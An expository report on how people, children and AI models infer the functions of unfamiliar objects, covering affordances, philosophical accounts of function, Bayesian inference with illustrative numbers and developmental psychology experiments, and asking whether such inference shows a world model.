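# Inferring the Function of Unfamiliar Objects as Evidence of World Models

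## What it means to infer an object's function

Function inference is working out what an object is for, or what it could do, without instruction or demonstration. People do it when they find an odd implement in someone else's kitchen drawer and guess that it removes the stones from cherries. Psychologists have studied the ability in children, adults and patients with brain injuries, and other research has examined it in animals. Roboticists have tried to give machines something like it. More recently, researchers have tested multimodal models, which are AI models that take images or video as well as text, on similar questions. If a model correctly describes what one could do with an object that is new to it, that might be evidence that it has an internal model of how physical things behave. This interpretation needs careful examination, starting with what "function" means.

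Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009), in *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, showed people line drawings of invented objects, each with a short story. In one story, Jack made the object for catching goldfish, and there is a place where the fish swim in. But everyone uses it for carrying bottles, and there is a place where the bottles go. The experimenters chose four drawings out of thirty because at least 85 percent of adults in a pre-test found the two functions equally plausible.

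There are at least four questions to ask about this object: what it could do, what its maker intended it for, what it is called, and how you would use it. It could hold fish, bottles and no doubt umbrellas, but Jack made it for goldfish, and how you would use it depends partly on what you need to carry. Defeyter and her co-authors asked some people "What is it really for?" and asked others whether it was really a fish catcher or a bottle carrier. On both questions, adults chose Jack's purpose for about three objects in four, compared with the two in four expected from guessing. Children of four and six who heard that only one person carried bottles in it named the object after Jack's purpose but showed no preference about what it was for. These questions are therefore separate, at least for some people, and anyone who writes a test that asks "What is this for?" and accepts a single answer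 has to choose which one the test is asking.

### Affordance, design function and use

In this report, an object's affordances are the actions it makes possible for a particular agent. The psychologist James J. Gibson, who coined the noun, used it slightly more broadly in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, to mean whatever the environment offers an animal, good or bad. A surface that is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high affords sitting, whatever its colour. Whether it works as a seat depends on the sitter, since knee-high for a child is not knee-high for an adult. Similarly, a human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

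A person can see an object's affordances without knowing what the object is. Gibson's example is a stone, which a person can use as a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer without settling on a label for it. An affordance also doesn't depend on what the agent wants at the moment. An apple affords eating to someone who has just had lunch, though not, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, to a cat. Some affordances depend on other people as well. A postbox affords posting a letter only in a community with a postal system, and someone unfamiliar with such systems could not learn just by looking at the box that somebody comes to empty it.

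Gibson described an affordance as neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like", and later researchers have disagreed about what that means. Turvey and colleagues (1981) proposed that affordances are dispositions of objects, as fragility is a disposition of glass. On their view, being climbable is a property of the stairs that pairs with the animal's ability to climb. Stoffregen (2003), in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, objected that this view is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals perceive affordances directly, and argued that affordances are properties of the animal and its environment together. Chemero (2003) argued that they are relations between the two.

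This disagreement matters little for the study of function inference, because both sides have to refer to an agent to specify an affordance. When someone asks an AI model without a body whether one could lift an object by its handle, the question is therefore about somebody else's hand, usually an adult human's. The right answer may be different for a robot's gripper.

A second, more important disagreement is over whether perceiving an affordance requires reasoning. Gibson held that the light reaching the eye carries enough information to specify what surfaces afford, so an animal can perceive this without reasoning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an ant that comes upon honey. For Gibson, the ant perceives something edible without first identifying it as honey, remembering that honey contains sugar and concluding that it can eat it. In the earliest published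 experiment on affordances, Warren (1984) found that people correctly judged which stairs they could climb, and that their judgments varied with leg length. Ecological psychologists (Gibson's followers) can readily explain this result, but it fits the opposing view about as well, on which people represent the stairs and their own legs internally and compute the answer. If Gibson was right, a person can judge an affordance correctly without an internal model.

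An object's design function is what its maker made it to do, while its use is what someone does with it on a given occasion, whatever the maker intended. Neither follows from the object's affordances. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007) observe that an ashtray and a soup bowl can be so alike in shape and material that they afford exactly the same activities. You could then learn everything the two objects can do by inspecting them and still not know which one is the ashtray. For that, you would need to know who made each object and why. Psychologists use the term "design stance" for explaining an object by what its maker intended.

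### Two philosophical accounts

Philosophers have wanted the word "function" for two rather different jobs. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, took a function to be a contribution to a larger system. The heart functions as a pump because it can pump and because this capacity helps to explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes around the body. The heart also makes a noise, but nobody explains circulation by the noise. Put schematically, a part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to some analysis of what *s* can do, if two conditions hold:

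- *x* is able to do *F* in *s*;
- the analysis adequately explains what *s* can do, and does so partly by appeal to *x*'s ability to do *F*.

The words "relative to some analysis" are essential. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, gives the example of a washing machine that cleans clothes but also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. Nothing in the machine itself determines which of these effects we should explain.

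Cummins argued against the traditional view that a thing's function explains why it is there, a view he also found in Larry Wright's paper *Functions* (1973). In one of his examples, a building collapsed and a fragment of stone fell onto a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there. For centuries, local people have told the time by its shadow. Cummins accepts that this standard use may give the fragment the function of a sundial, but the fragment is not there because it casts a shadow, since nobody put it there.

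Millikan's own account, first published in 1984, bases function on history. Roughly, an item has a *proper function* if it descends by copying from earlier items and something those items did helps explain why they, rather than their competitors, kept being copied. Corkscrews exist today because earlier corkscrews pulled corks. On this account, an item can have a function it is unable to perform, which Cummins's account by itself does not allow. A deaf ear's proper function is still hearing, and a corkscrew with its screw snapped off is still for pulling corks.

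A brand-new device has no ancestors, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*, Millikan holds that it can derive its proper function from an intention. Someone who sets out to make a can opener gives the result the function of opening cans, even if it works in a completely new way or does not work. Millikan does not regard the two accounts as rivals and complains that other philosophers keep treating them as if they were.

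The answers can differ widely for a single object. Suppose someone without a screwdriver uses a coin to open the battery compartment of a toy. Turning the screw is an affordance of the coin for a person with fingers, provided that the coin's edge fits the slot. It is also the coin's use on this occasion. In Cummins's sense, the coin functions as a screwdriver, because its capacity to pass on a twist helps explain how the compartment came open. Its proper function is still to serve as money, and its name is still "coin". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Karen Neander holds that a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function at that moment. The same presumably applies to the coin.

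An observer who knows about screws but has never come across money could work out from the disc and the slot that the disc would turn the screw, but not that the disc is money. John Searle, in the same encyclopedia entry, treats the function of money as something people impose by collective acceptance, on objects as different as gold ingots and bitcoin. So looking at an object can reveal its affordances, but it can reveal its design function only to the extent that the purpose has constrained the shape, as it has for a corkscrew but hardly at all for a coin.

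### How new the object is

The coin is also familiar to everyone. Studies of function inference differ as much in the novelty of their objects as in their questions, and it helps to divide novelty into four levels.

1. A new example of a known kind, such as a corkscrew with an unusual handle. Recognising it as a corkscrew is enough, because the function comes with the name.
2. A known object in a new use, such as the coin on the screw. Here the usual function does not give the answer, and may get in the way of it.
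3. A rare kind. Most people have never handled a flint hide scraper, but archaeologists have written about them at length.
4. A kind that did not exist before the test, such as Jack's fish catcher when the experimenters first drew it.

Only the third and fourth steps involve strictly unfamiliar objects, meaning objects of a kind the person or system has not encountered. Each finding in the later sections appears with its step on this scale, because readers could easily mistake a result about paperclips and bricks for one about unfamiliar objects.

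An object's place on the scale depends on who takes the test and when. A flint scraper may be unfamiliar to a museum visitor but thoroughly familiar to a model whose training data include the relevant archaeology. Objects can also move down the scale over time. The fish catcher has been in print since 2009, with its picture and both of its functions on the same page, so it is at most a rare kind for a model trained on that page. A new kind of object also usually has some familiar parts. People could follow the story about Jack's object because they already knew about bottles and could see where one would go.

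The fourth step also has a scoring problem. An object invented for a test has no history of copying, so its design function is whatever its inventor intended, and the fish catcher shows that it may not be possible to infer that intention from the shape. A tester who wants to check answers against the object itself does better to ask what it can do, because someone can try it and see.

### World models and grounding

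A person or system can answer most questions about a corkscrew with an unusual handle by remembering kinds of objects and their names. Those who claim that something more is going on with stranger objects usually mean that the person or system has a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict what would follow from an event or action, including ones it has not seen. There are formal definitions, but none that everyone accepts. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several informal ones, which she interprets as describing representations that capture causes in a compressed form, as opposed to large sets of statistical associations.

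One of Mitchell's examples shows association without prediction. Researchers trained a neural network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and it did well on photographs like those in its training set. They then noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers and malignant lesions had tended to appear together in the training set. The network had no way to predict that removing the ruler would leave the lesion unchanged. A system could similarly link corkscrews with wine bottles because the two appeared together many thousands of times in its training data. A better sign of a world model would be a correct prediction of what happens if the screw is only a few millimetres long or made of wax.

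World models also differ in how much they can answer. Mitchell borrows an ordering from Jacob Andreas of MIT, illustrated with the solar system. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows their relative positions at different times. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that represents gravity. Someone who knows how the arms of a corkscrew rise as the screw goes in has something like an orrery. Predicting what would happen to the wax screw requires a simulator, although perhaps a crude one that covers little besides soft and hard materials. Andreas advises specifying which questions a supposed model can answer, and this applies to models of tools as much as to models of planets.

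An answer is *grounded* when it depends on the properties of the object in front of the system and not only on words associated with that object. Suppose a system is shown a photograph of the corkscrew with the snapped screw. "It is for opening wine" is still true in Millikan's sense, but the system could produce that answer from the word "corkscrew" alone. It has to use the picture to tell whether this corkscrew will open a bottle, because that depends on the break. Even a grounded answer doesn't show that the system has a world model, since it might respond to the break only because broken things and failure go together in its training data.

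The first of two claims to examine is that success at function inference shows that a person, animal or machine has a world model. Gibson would have resisted this claim about affordances, and the skin-lesion network gives a different reason for caution. The second claim is that an agent's world model helps an observer predict what the agent will do in new situations. This could be true even if function inference is a poor way to detect world models. It could also be false when function inference does detect them, because what an agent does depends on its aims as well as on what it can foresee.

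## Different ways to arrive at the right answer

Suppose Ana is clearing out her grandfather's kitchen and finds a steel tool at the back of a drawer. Two bars cross at a pin, like the halves of a pair of scissors. On one side, each bar ends in a blunt, hollowed jaw 2 cm from the pin. On the other side, it runs 20 cm to a handle with a red rubber grip. Ana correctly guesses that the tool is for cracking nuts. She could have reached that answer in at least five ways, most of which involve no idea of what the tool would do to a nut.

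### Five routes

Ana may simply have recognised the tool. If she has seen nutcrackers like this one before, she may remember the name and what the tool is for. She could also have learned its function from a label on the drawer, in which case she would hardly need to look at the tool.

If she has never seen a nutcracker, she may have compared the tool to something she knows. It looks a lot like a pair of pliers, and pliers grip small hard things. She infers that the tool does the same, but she doesn't call it pliers because she knows it isn't a pair.

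She could also have inferred the object's use from its parts, since a blade cuts, a spout pours and a jaw squeezes. Associating parts with uses is quick, and it works even for an object that resembles no known kind, if its parts are familiar. But this method ignores how the parts fit together, so it would lead her to conclude that a tool whose jaw has rusted open can still squeeze.

The causal route is to work out what the structure would do. A bar that turns on a pin is in balance when force times distance from the pin is the same on both sides:

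force at jaw × 2 cm = force at handle × 20 cm

The force at the jaw is therefore ten times the force at the handle. If Ana squeezes with 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 5 kg bag of potatoes, the jaws press with 500 newtons, ignoring friction and any bending of the bars. In exchange, the jaws move only a tenth as far as the handles. That suits a nut, which is small and brittle and takes a large force over a short distance to break. Ana doesn't need the arithmetic, only a rough sense that long handles make the jaws press harder. If that sense also gave her the right expectations about pivoted tools she had never handled, it would count as a modest world model.

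Finally, Ana could have asked what the maker wanted the tool to do. Someone who gave it hollow jaws and long handles presumably wanted to hold something round and press it hard. Kelemen, Seston and Saint Georges (2012), in *The Designing Mind*, report that children show the beginnings of such reasoning at three and do it explicitly at four. This reasoning depends only partly on physics. Ana has to know that long handles help with pressing to conclude that the maker wanted to press hard, but she needs no mechanics to interpret a walnut stamped on the handle.

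Researchers can separate some of these routes by choosing the options carefully. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote twenty questions in which the objects associated with a task are unsuitable for it. In one, a person has to drive in a nail without a hammer. A saucepan would work because it is heavy, solid and flat, even though it isn't associated with hammers. A screwdriver is, but it would be little use. Each question offered two associated objects, one suitable object and one irrelevant object, and 100 British adults chose the suitable one about 86 percent of the time.

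The participants could not have done that by picking whatever usually goes with a hammer, but they might have relied on a more specific association between heavy, flat things and pounding. When Gjerde and colleagues asked them how they had solved the problems, 65 percent said they had visualised them, 23 percent said they had reasoned about the objects' properties, and 12 percent said they had used intuition. People are not always good judges of how they reached an answer, so these reports are only weak evidence for the causal route. All the objects were familiar, so the questions belong at the second step of the novelty scale, a known object in a new use.

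*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) used shapes designed to be unfamiliar, which belong at the fourth step. In its computer game, the player tries to get a red object into a green area by choosing one of three shapes and placing it in a two-dimensional scene, where it can fall and can block, prop up or launch other objects. The 94 players solved 81 percent of the levels on average, in about four and a half attempts. Twelve of the levels formed six pairs of scenes that differed only slightly. In four of those pairs, players' first placements, made before any feedback, differed reliably between the two scenes.

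These players had no names to recall and few associations to draw on, so they probably used some sort of causal reasoning. Allen and colleagues propose that people begin with a sense of which actions are worth considering, such as placing a tool above or below something that can move, and then try out those actions in a rough mental simulation. Across the levels, the success rates of a computer model that works this way correlated at 0.86 with the players' success rates. But the players still needed several attempts, so any simulation they ran was far from exact. They also needed expectations to narrow the search, as does someone guessing what a tool is for.

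### The inference as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how prior expectations combine with what an observer sees:

P(function | structure) ∝ P(structure | function) × P(function)

The term on the left is the probability that the object has a certain function, given its structure. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that an object made for that purpose would have this structure. The last term, the prior, is how probable that function was before Ana looked closely, which depends on things like whether she found the tool in a kitchen or a workshop. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to one, Ana would divide each product by the sum of all the products.

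Here is the calculation for three candidate functions. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate function | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability given the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking nuts | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 63% |
| Picking up sugar lumps | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 6% |
| Pressing caps onto bottles | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 31% |

Sugar lumps start as the most likely answer and end as the least likely, because hardly anyone would build such powerful jaws to lift sugar. Bottle caps fit the structure best, but tools for them are rarer in kitchens. If Ana ignored the prior and went by fit alone, she would wrongly choose bottle caps.

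The likelihood of 0.20 for cracking nuts could come from causal reasoning. Breaking a nut takes a lot of force, which a short jaw and a long handle supply, so a fair share of people making a nutcracker would arrive at a similar design. The likelihood could also come from memory, if about one in five of the nutcrackers Ana has seen had these proportions. The rest of the calculation and the answer are the same either way, so a correct answer does not by itself show that anyone reasoned about causes. Ana could also skip the calculation and remember that things of this shape crack nuts.

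In this form, the rule is about design function, because the sum treats the three candidates as alternative purposes that a single maker might have had. Affordances don't exclude one another, so the same tool may well be able to crack a nut, press on a cap and, with some care, lift a sugar lump. Someone who wants to know what the tool could do has to consider each action separately, and the habits of toolmakers are then of little help.

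### Moving the pin

Moving the pin to the other end puts it 20 cm from the jaws and 2 cm from the handles, while the bars, jaws and red grips stay the same. The two versions form a matched pair, meaning two objects that look nearly alike but differ in one feature that changes what they can do. A squeeze of 50 newtons now gives only 5 newtons at the jaws, which swing ten times as far as the handles. This version is too weak to crack a walnut, but it could pick up a sugar lump without crushing it.

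Someone who recognised the original as a nutcracker would probably still call this one a nutcracker, unless they remember where a nutcracker's pin goes. Someone who compared the tool to pliers would also give the old answer, although if they know long-jawed tongs they might now think of those instead. Someone who associates jaws with squeezing would have no reason to change their answer, since the jaws are still there. Only someone using the causal route has to change their answer, and they can also work out what happens at pin positions in between. With the pin in the middle, 11 cm from both ends, the jaws would press as hard as the hand.

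An observer thinking about the maker would wonder why anyone put the pin there. To answer "to handle something gently, or to open the jaws wide", the observer has to know how the pin's position affects the jaws. Without that knowledge, the odd position suggests only that the maker had some reason for it.

In Bayes' rule, causal reasoning changes the likelihoods. If they become 0.01 for nuts, 0.20 for sugar lumps and 0.01 for bottle caps (again invented), the probability of sugar lumps rises to 97 percent and that of nuts falls to 2 percent. Someone whose remembered pairings leave out the pin keeps the earlier likelihoods and still gives nuts a probability of 63 percent.

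A rich enough memory could pass this test too. A person who has handled both bolt cutters and salad tongs may have noticed that short jaws with long handles go with hard jobs and the reverse with delicate ones, and never have wondered why. That person would give the right use for both versions of Ana's tool. But the association contains nothing about movement, so it would not help with a question such as how far the jaws travel when the handles close by 1 cm. (With the moved pin, they travel about 10 cm.)

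Psychologists face the same difficulty outside the study of tools. *Constructing Causal Stories* (2026) tests whether people learn to predict what happens next by building mental models that mirror part of the world's causal structure, or by learning simple mappings from features to outcomes. Three experiments supported mental models, partly because of what people misremembered. Mistakes can be more informative than successes here because the two accounts often predict the same right answer but different wrong ones.

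### Working back to a maker's purpose

In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) studied a case of the maker route that involves almost no physics. Sixty people acted as designers of simple rooms on a computer screen. They knew which key opened which door and placed the keys on trays to help a later player, who did not know. The keys looked identical, so the player could not use their shape to match them to doors. Fifty other people then saw the most common arrangement for each room and rated how strongly they believed that each key opened each door.

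In one room, the key lay on a central tray equally far from both doors, but people favoured door 2. A helpful designer with a key for door 1 would have put it on one of the trays on the left. Ying and colleagues model this inference with Bayes' rule, where the likelihood is the probability that a helpful designer would put the key there if it opened a given door. The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with players' ratings, compared with 0.91 for a rule based only on distance. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence that players reasoned about the designer is modest. The evidence that designers thought about the player is much stronger, with correlations of 0.95 against 0.32. Keys and doors are familiar objects, and only the pairing between them was new.

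Physical consequences matter more in a study of kitchens. Yang, Wong and colleagues, in *From chopped to cooked*, drew 18 small kitchens in the style of a video game and asked one group of people how long a cook would take to make a tomato salad or an onion salad in each. Another group judged which of the two salads each kitchen was designed for. The difference between the first group's time estimates predicted the second group's judgments almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. In their model, the probability that a kitchen is for a given dish depends on the number of steps the cook has to take:

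P(dish | kitchen) ∝ exp(−λ × steps)

Here λ sets how strongly a difference in steps affects the probability. If a tomato salad takes 20 steps, an onion salad takes 30 and λ is 0.1 (numbers invented for illustration), the model gives tomato salad a probability of 73 percent. The formula has no separate prior, so it treats both dishes as equally likely in advance.

Yang and colleagues also asked whether kitchens were designed for one cook or two. Estimated time savings predicted these judgments much less well, with a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers added the number of cutting boards to the prediction, the correlation rose to 0.97. People seem to have combined an idea of how the cooking would go with a simple association between two boards and two cooks. The cutting-board analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that people can combine more than one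 method in a single judgment. The kitchens were new examples of a known kind, the first step on the novelty scale.

People also use physical knowledge to learn about the people who made an object. *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning* models how people judge whether one toolmaker copied another. According to the model, people should consider which materials the makers had and which of those would work, as well as how similar the tools are. If wire was the only material that would bend, two people who both made wire hooks may not have copied each other.

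### The HIPE account

If an observer can see an object's structure and what someone does with it, the reason it was made may no longer matter. This idea is central to HIPE, a theory of function by the psychologists Barsalou, Sloman and Chaigneau. The letters refer to an object's design history, the intentions of the people involved, the object's physical structure and the events during its use. In this theory, people understand an object through a small causal chain in which its design history explains its structure, the user's goal explains the user's action, and structure and action together produce the outcome. *The Role of Function in Categories* (2008) adds that function matters most in classifying and naming objects when people understand how these elements are related.

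Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman tested the theory in 2004 with stories about mops, pencils and whistles. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024) describes the experiments and gives the ratings. In the mop story, Jane wants to wipe up a spill, so she makes an object from a bundle of thick cloth and a four-foot stick. Later John, who also has a spill to wipe up, finds the object and presses the cloth against the water. Each of the other versions breaks one link in the chain. For example, one compromises the object's structure by making the bundle from plastic bags instead of cloth.

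People rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether John was likely to have wiped up the spill, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether "mop" was an appropriate name for the object. Averaged over the three kinds of object, ratings fell by the following amounts when one link was spoiled:

| Spoiled link | Did it work? | Does it show the function? | Does the name fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
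| Design history | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| User's goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Physical structure | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| User's action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

The action and the structure mattered far more than the goal and the history for the outcome and the function. HIPE explains this by their positions in the chain. Jane's reasons affect the spill only through what she built, so they add little once people know she built a cloth on a stick. They did add something, though, because ratings in a second experiment fell further when both the history and the goal were spoiled than when only one was. Structure mattered most for the name. Jane's mop is a new example of a very familiar kind of object, so these results may not carry over to stranger ones.

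The design history should matter more when part of the structure is hidden. If Ana's tool were inside a case and she knew only that somebody had made it for nuts, she could infer that it pressed hard. *Inference and coherence in causal-based artifact categorization* offers some support for the idea that missing information changes how people reason. In four experiments, people who received all the information about an object categorised it by its individual properties and showed no sign of checking whether those properties fitted together. This changed when one property was hidden.

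People favour the maker's purpose even when it makes no physical difference, as adults did with Jack's fish catcher, and this is a harder problem for a purely causal account. *Why do People Prefer Historically Intended Functions?* (Chaigneau, Castillo and Martinez, 2007) used invented objects, such as a sharpened wooden stake partly covered by a metal tube. Some people read that its inventor used it for tattooing and an assistant used it to get the soft centre out of a fruit, and others read the reverse. Earlier participants had judged the object about equally good at both jobs. The 48 students in the first experiment still rated the inventor's purpose higher on average, though about 30 percent of them leaned the other way. The objects were new (the fourth step of the scale), so the students could not have been remembering what such things are usually for.

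People might have assumed that an object does best what its inventor made it for. Chaigneau and colleagues tested a related idea, that people treat good performance as evidence of the inventor's purpose, using objects that did one of two jobs clearly better than the other. People preferred the inventor's purpose even when the object was bad at it. In *Creators' intentions bias judgments of function independently from causal inferences*, people rated the intended function higher as the object's function, even though they did not think the objects performed it more efficiently.

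This is compatible with the mop ratings if people can predict what an object will do without considering its inventor's purpose, and use that purpose only to decide which of two workable functions is the "real" one.

A language model can also reproduce the mop ratings without having handled a mop. Musker and Pavlick gave the same stories to GPT-4, a 2023 model, and its ratings on the seven-point scale had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ones. They are reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 understands mops as people do. They argue that if a system trained on text, or on text and images, can produce this pattern, the pattern may not show that people's answers are grounded either. The stories had also been in print for nearly twenty years, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data.

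### What each route predicts

Changing the object or the question gives better evidence of which route an observer used than a single answer does. The predictions below assume that the observer uses only one route and has no detailed memory of tools with the pin in different places. Real observers often mix routes, as the kitchen judgments suggest.

| Route | Hide the name | Change a decisive feature (move the pin) | Change an irrelevant feature (recolour the grips) | Ask for a physical consequence (how far do the jaws move?) |
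|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the object | Fails if the name was the only clue; otherwise no change | Usually gives the old answer, now wrong | May fail if the object no longer looks typical | Gives only remembered facts about the kind |
| Likening it to a known kind | Little change | Gives the old answer unless another kind now looks closer | May change if the object now looks more like another kind | Borrows the consequence from the known kind, which may be wrong |
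| Associating a part with a use | No change while the parts are visible | Gives the old answer, because the parts are still there | No change unless the colour has its own associations | Gives a stock effect, such as "it squeezes", but no distance |
| Working out causally what it would do | No change | Changes the answer in the right direction | No change | Correct, as far as the causal model is accurate |
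| Asking what a maker wanted | Loses one clue to the purpose | Changes correctly only if the observer knows what the feature does | May change, if the colour looks like a deliberate choice | No answer without causal knowledge as well |

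## Experiments with children

A three-year-old has handled far fewer tools than Ana has, and an experimenter can easily build one that no child has ever seen. Developmental psychologists have built such objects since at least the 1970s, mostly to study how children learn words. In a typical experiment, an adult shows a child an odd object with an invented name, such as "bem", and then two more objects. One looks like the bem but does a different job, while the other looks different but does the same job. The adult asks which one is also a bem.

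A child who chooses the object that does the same job is naming by function, but may not have inferred that function. In many of these experiments, the adult has already demonstrated what every object does, so the child only has to decide whether function matters for the name. In fewer experiments, the child has to work out what the objects could do. Only these experiments test function inference, although the others help show what children think a function is.

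### When an adult shows the function

*Conditions Under Which Function Information Attenuates Name Extension via Shape* (Truxaw, Krasnow and colleagues, 2006) reports results from 154 three- and four-year-olds in California. In one of the four sets of objects, the named object, the "bem", was a rectangle of felt that cleans glass. The lookalike was a rectangle of sandpaper that smooths wood, and the object with the same function as the bem was a pyramid-shaped sponge. Some children heard only the name of the first object. The rest also saw the experimenter act out its function and heard what it can do, what she uses it for, or what somebody made it for. For some of these children, she explained the other two objects in the same way.

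The table gives the average number of times, out of four, that children chose the lookalike. Guessing would give 2.

| What the child learned about the first object | Other objects not explained | Other objects explained |
|---|---|---|
| Its name only | 3.27 | (not tested) |
| Its name and what it can do | 2.67 | 1.50 |
| Its name and what the experimenter uses it for | 2.69 | 1.75 |
| Its name and what somebody made it for | 2.52 | 1.59 |

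Children who knew only the name chose the lookalike about 82 percent of the time, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. Landau, Smith and Jones (1998) and others have taken it to mean that young children attach names to shapes, and that function becomes central to word meaning only later, perhaps at about six. In some earlier experiments, young children relied on shape even when they knew the functions.

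Kemler Nelson, O'Neil and Asher (2008), in *A Mutually Facilitative Relationship Between Learning Names and Learning Concepts*, object that many of those experiments used objects whose functions had no sensible connection with their shape, unlike most real tools. A child has little reason to classify an object by its function if the function doesn't explain how the object looks. The results in the table also count against a rigid shape bias, because children who saw what all three objects did chose the one with the same function about 60 percent of the time. Truxaw and colleagues suggest that children go by shape as a default because it is usually a good cue to function.

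The names in this experiment were more novel than the objects. Some of the objects were only new examples of kinds that children already know, such as sponges and cushions, which put them at the first step on the novelty scale. However new the objects were, children who had seen every function did not have to infer any.

Other experiments required more of the children, even though an adult showed them the function. In *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (Kemler Nelson, Frankenfield and colleagues, 2000), four-year-olds saw what a new object did and then decided which other objects shared its name. They relied on function more often when it plausibly explained the structure they could see. Ana's tool would hold down a pile of papers, but that would not explain its jaws, whereas cracking nuts would. To respond to this difference, a child has to connect the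 function with the structure and not just remember the demonstration. In terms of Bayes' rule, the child needs some sense of the likelihood.

Four-year-olds in the same study also relied on function more often when they answered slowly, which suggests that they were thinking about it. They relied on function more when extending a name than when judging which objects were similar, so they had noticed the lookalike.

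Children's questions show a similar interest in function. In *When Children Ask, "What Is It?"* (Kemler Nelson, Egan and Holt, 2004), 96 children aged two to four could ask an adult about unfamiliar objects. Children who were told an object's name tended to ask something else, while those who were told its function seemed satisfied. In *Was It Designed To Do That?* (Asher and Kemler Nelson, 2008), some three- and four-year-olds saw a function that explained an object's structure. Others saw something the object could do but that was an implausible reason for making it that way, and they asked more follow-up questions about function.

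Children sometimes guess an object's function by asking a question. Kemler Nelson, O'Neil and Asher gave 32 four-year-olds several objects, including a cherry pitter presented as a tool for putting holes in Play-Doh. A cherry pitter is a rare kind of object, the third step on the scale, and was probably new to most of these children. Half of the children learned what the objects did, and the other half heard irrelevant facts, such as that the experimenter had found one in a closet. Those who learned the functions later recalled an average of 1.44 of the four object names, compared with 0.69 for the others. Six of the 16 children who had not learned the functions asked about them or made guesses, such as "Does it swing?"

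### When the child has to work it out

Deborah Kemler Nelson and eleven of her students at Swarthmore College had already used a cleverer design in *Principle-Based Inferences in Young Children's Categorization* (1995). Children aged three to six met an invented object with two possible functions, but each child saw and practised only one of them. The child then judged which of several other objects had the same name, without seeing any of them in use. The experimenters had built each of these objects to perform only one of the two functions, and a child could tell which by looking.

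The children's choices depended systematically on which function they had practised. Within each study, all the children saw the same objects, so overall appearance can't explain why their answers differed. They must have worked out something about what the test objects could do. Some test objects closely resembled the original but lacked one of its functions, so they formed matched pairs with it, as Ana's tool does with the version whose pin was moved. This is good evidence that children of this age can infer a function from structure, at least once they know which function to look for, but it doesn't show that they could have thought of the function themselves.

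Even younger children can sometimes find the function without help. *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions* (Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues, 2000) reports three experiments in which 112 two-year-olds were tested with new objects whose functions followed simply from their visible structure. In the second experiment, nobody demonstrated the functions of the named objects, but the children still extended the names to other objects with the same function. However, they discovered the functions for themselves, and a child who finds out what an object does by trying it may not have predicted it. In the third experiment, every test object had a discernible function, so the children could not succeed just by preferring an object that did something.

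In *Form-function correspondences in children's inference*, McCarrell and Callanan (1995) showed two- and four-year-olds pairs of line-drawn animals and asked which one had a particular ability. Without handling anything, even the younger children picked the animal whose form suited the ability. In a second study, with new animal forms, the children relied more on similarity of form than on a shared name, provided that the form had an intuitive connection with the ability. Because the drawings showed animals rather than tools, no maker's purpose could have guided the answers. The children could, however, have succeeded by associating a part with an ability, which is much simpler than working out how a mechanism moves.

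In all these experiments the child chose among options. *Developmental changes in information central to artifact representation* (Defeyter, Avons and German, 2007) came closer to the situation in Ana's kitchen by asking children to suggest functions themselves. In its third experiment, 20 five-year-olds and 20 seven-year-olds saw four invented objects, including a T-shaped piece of wood, a clear cylinder with a hinged lid and a round cloth with beads sewn into its hem. An adult called the wooden one a Bif, said that Billy had made it, and asked "What do you think Billy might have made this Bif for?". The child had three minutes to give as many answers as possible.

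These objects belong at the fourth step of the scale. The researchers avoided its scoring problem by asking about Billy's purpose but scoring what the object could do. An answer counted if it was mechanically plausible, related to the object's shape or properties, and had a goal, so "roll it" would not count unless the child added a purpose such as flattening something. Seven-year-olds gave reliably more acceptable answers than five-year-olds. This would be expected if function inference improves with age, but the score also rewards children who talk more and does not measure the quality of a child's best answer.

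### The maker's intention

Billy's name may have meant less to the children than to the adults who wrote the question. Kelemen, Seston and Saint Georges hold that children start to reason explicitly about an object's maker at four. Other psychologists put the age at about six, and the disagreement has continued since the 1990s. Casler and Kelemen (2007) write that sensitivity to design appears in the late preschool years, and note that some estimates are as late as six or seven.

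Both sides have relied on stories like the one about Jack's fish catcher. German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, summarise the early results. Kelemen (1999) found that four-year-olds chose the original purpose as the object's function 61 percent of the time, above chance but well below adults' 86 percent. German and Johnson found that five-year-olds chose the two purposes equally often. In both studies, however, children chose the original purpose when the other activity was accidental.

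So the children distinguished what somebody meant to do from what merely happened, but the younger ones did not reliably give the maker's intention priority over another person's. German and Defeyter propose that, for a young child, any goal that someone deliberately uses an object for can be its function. But when German and Johnson (2002) offered five-year-olds two possible names for the same objects, the children preferred the designer's.

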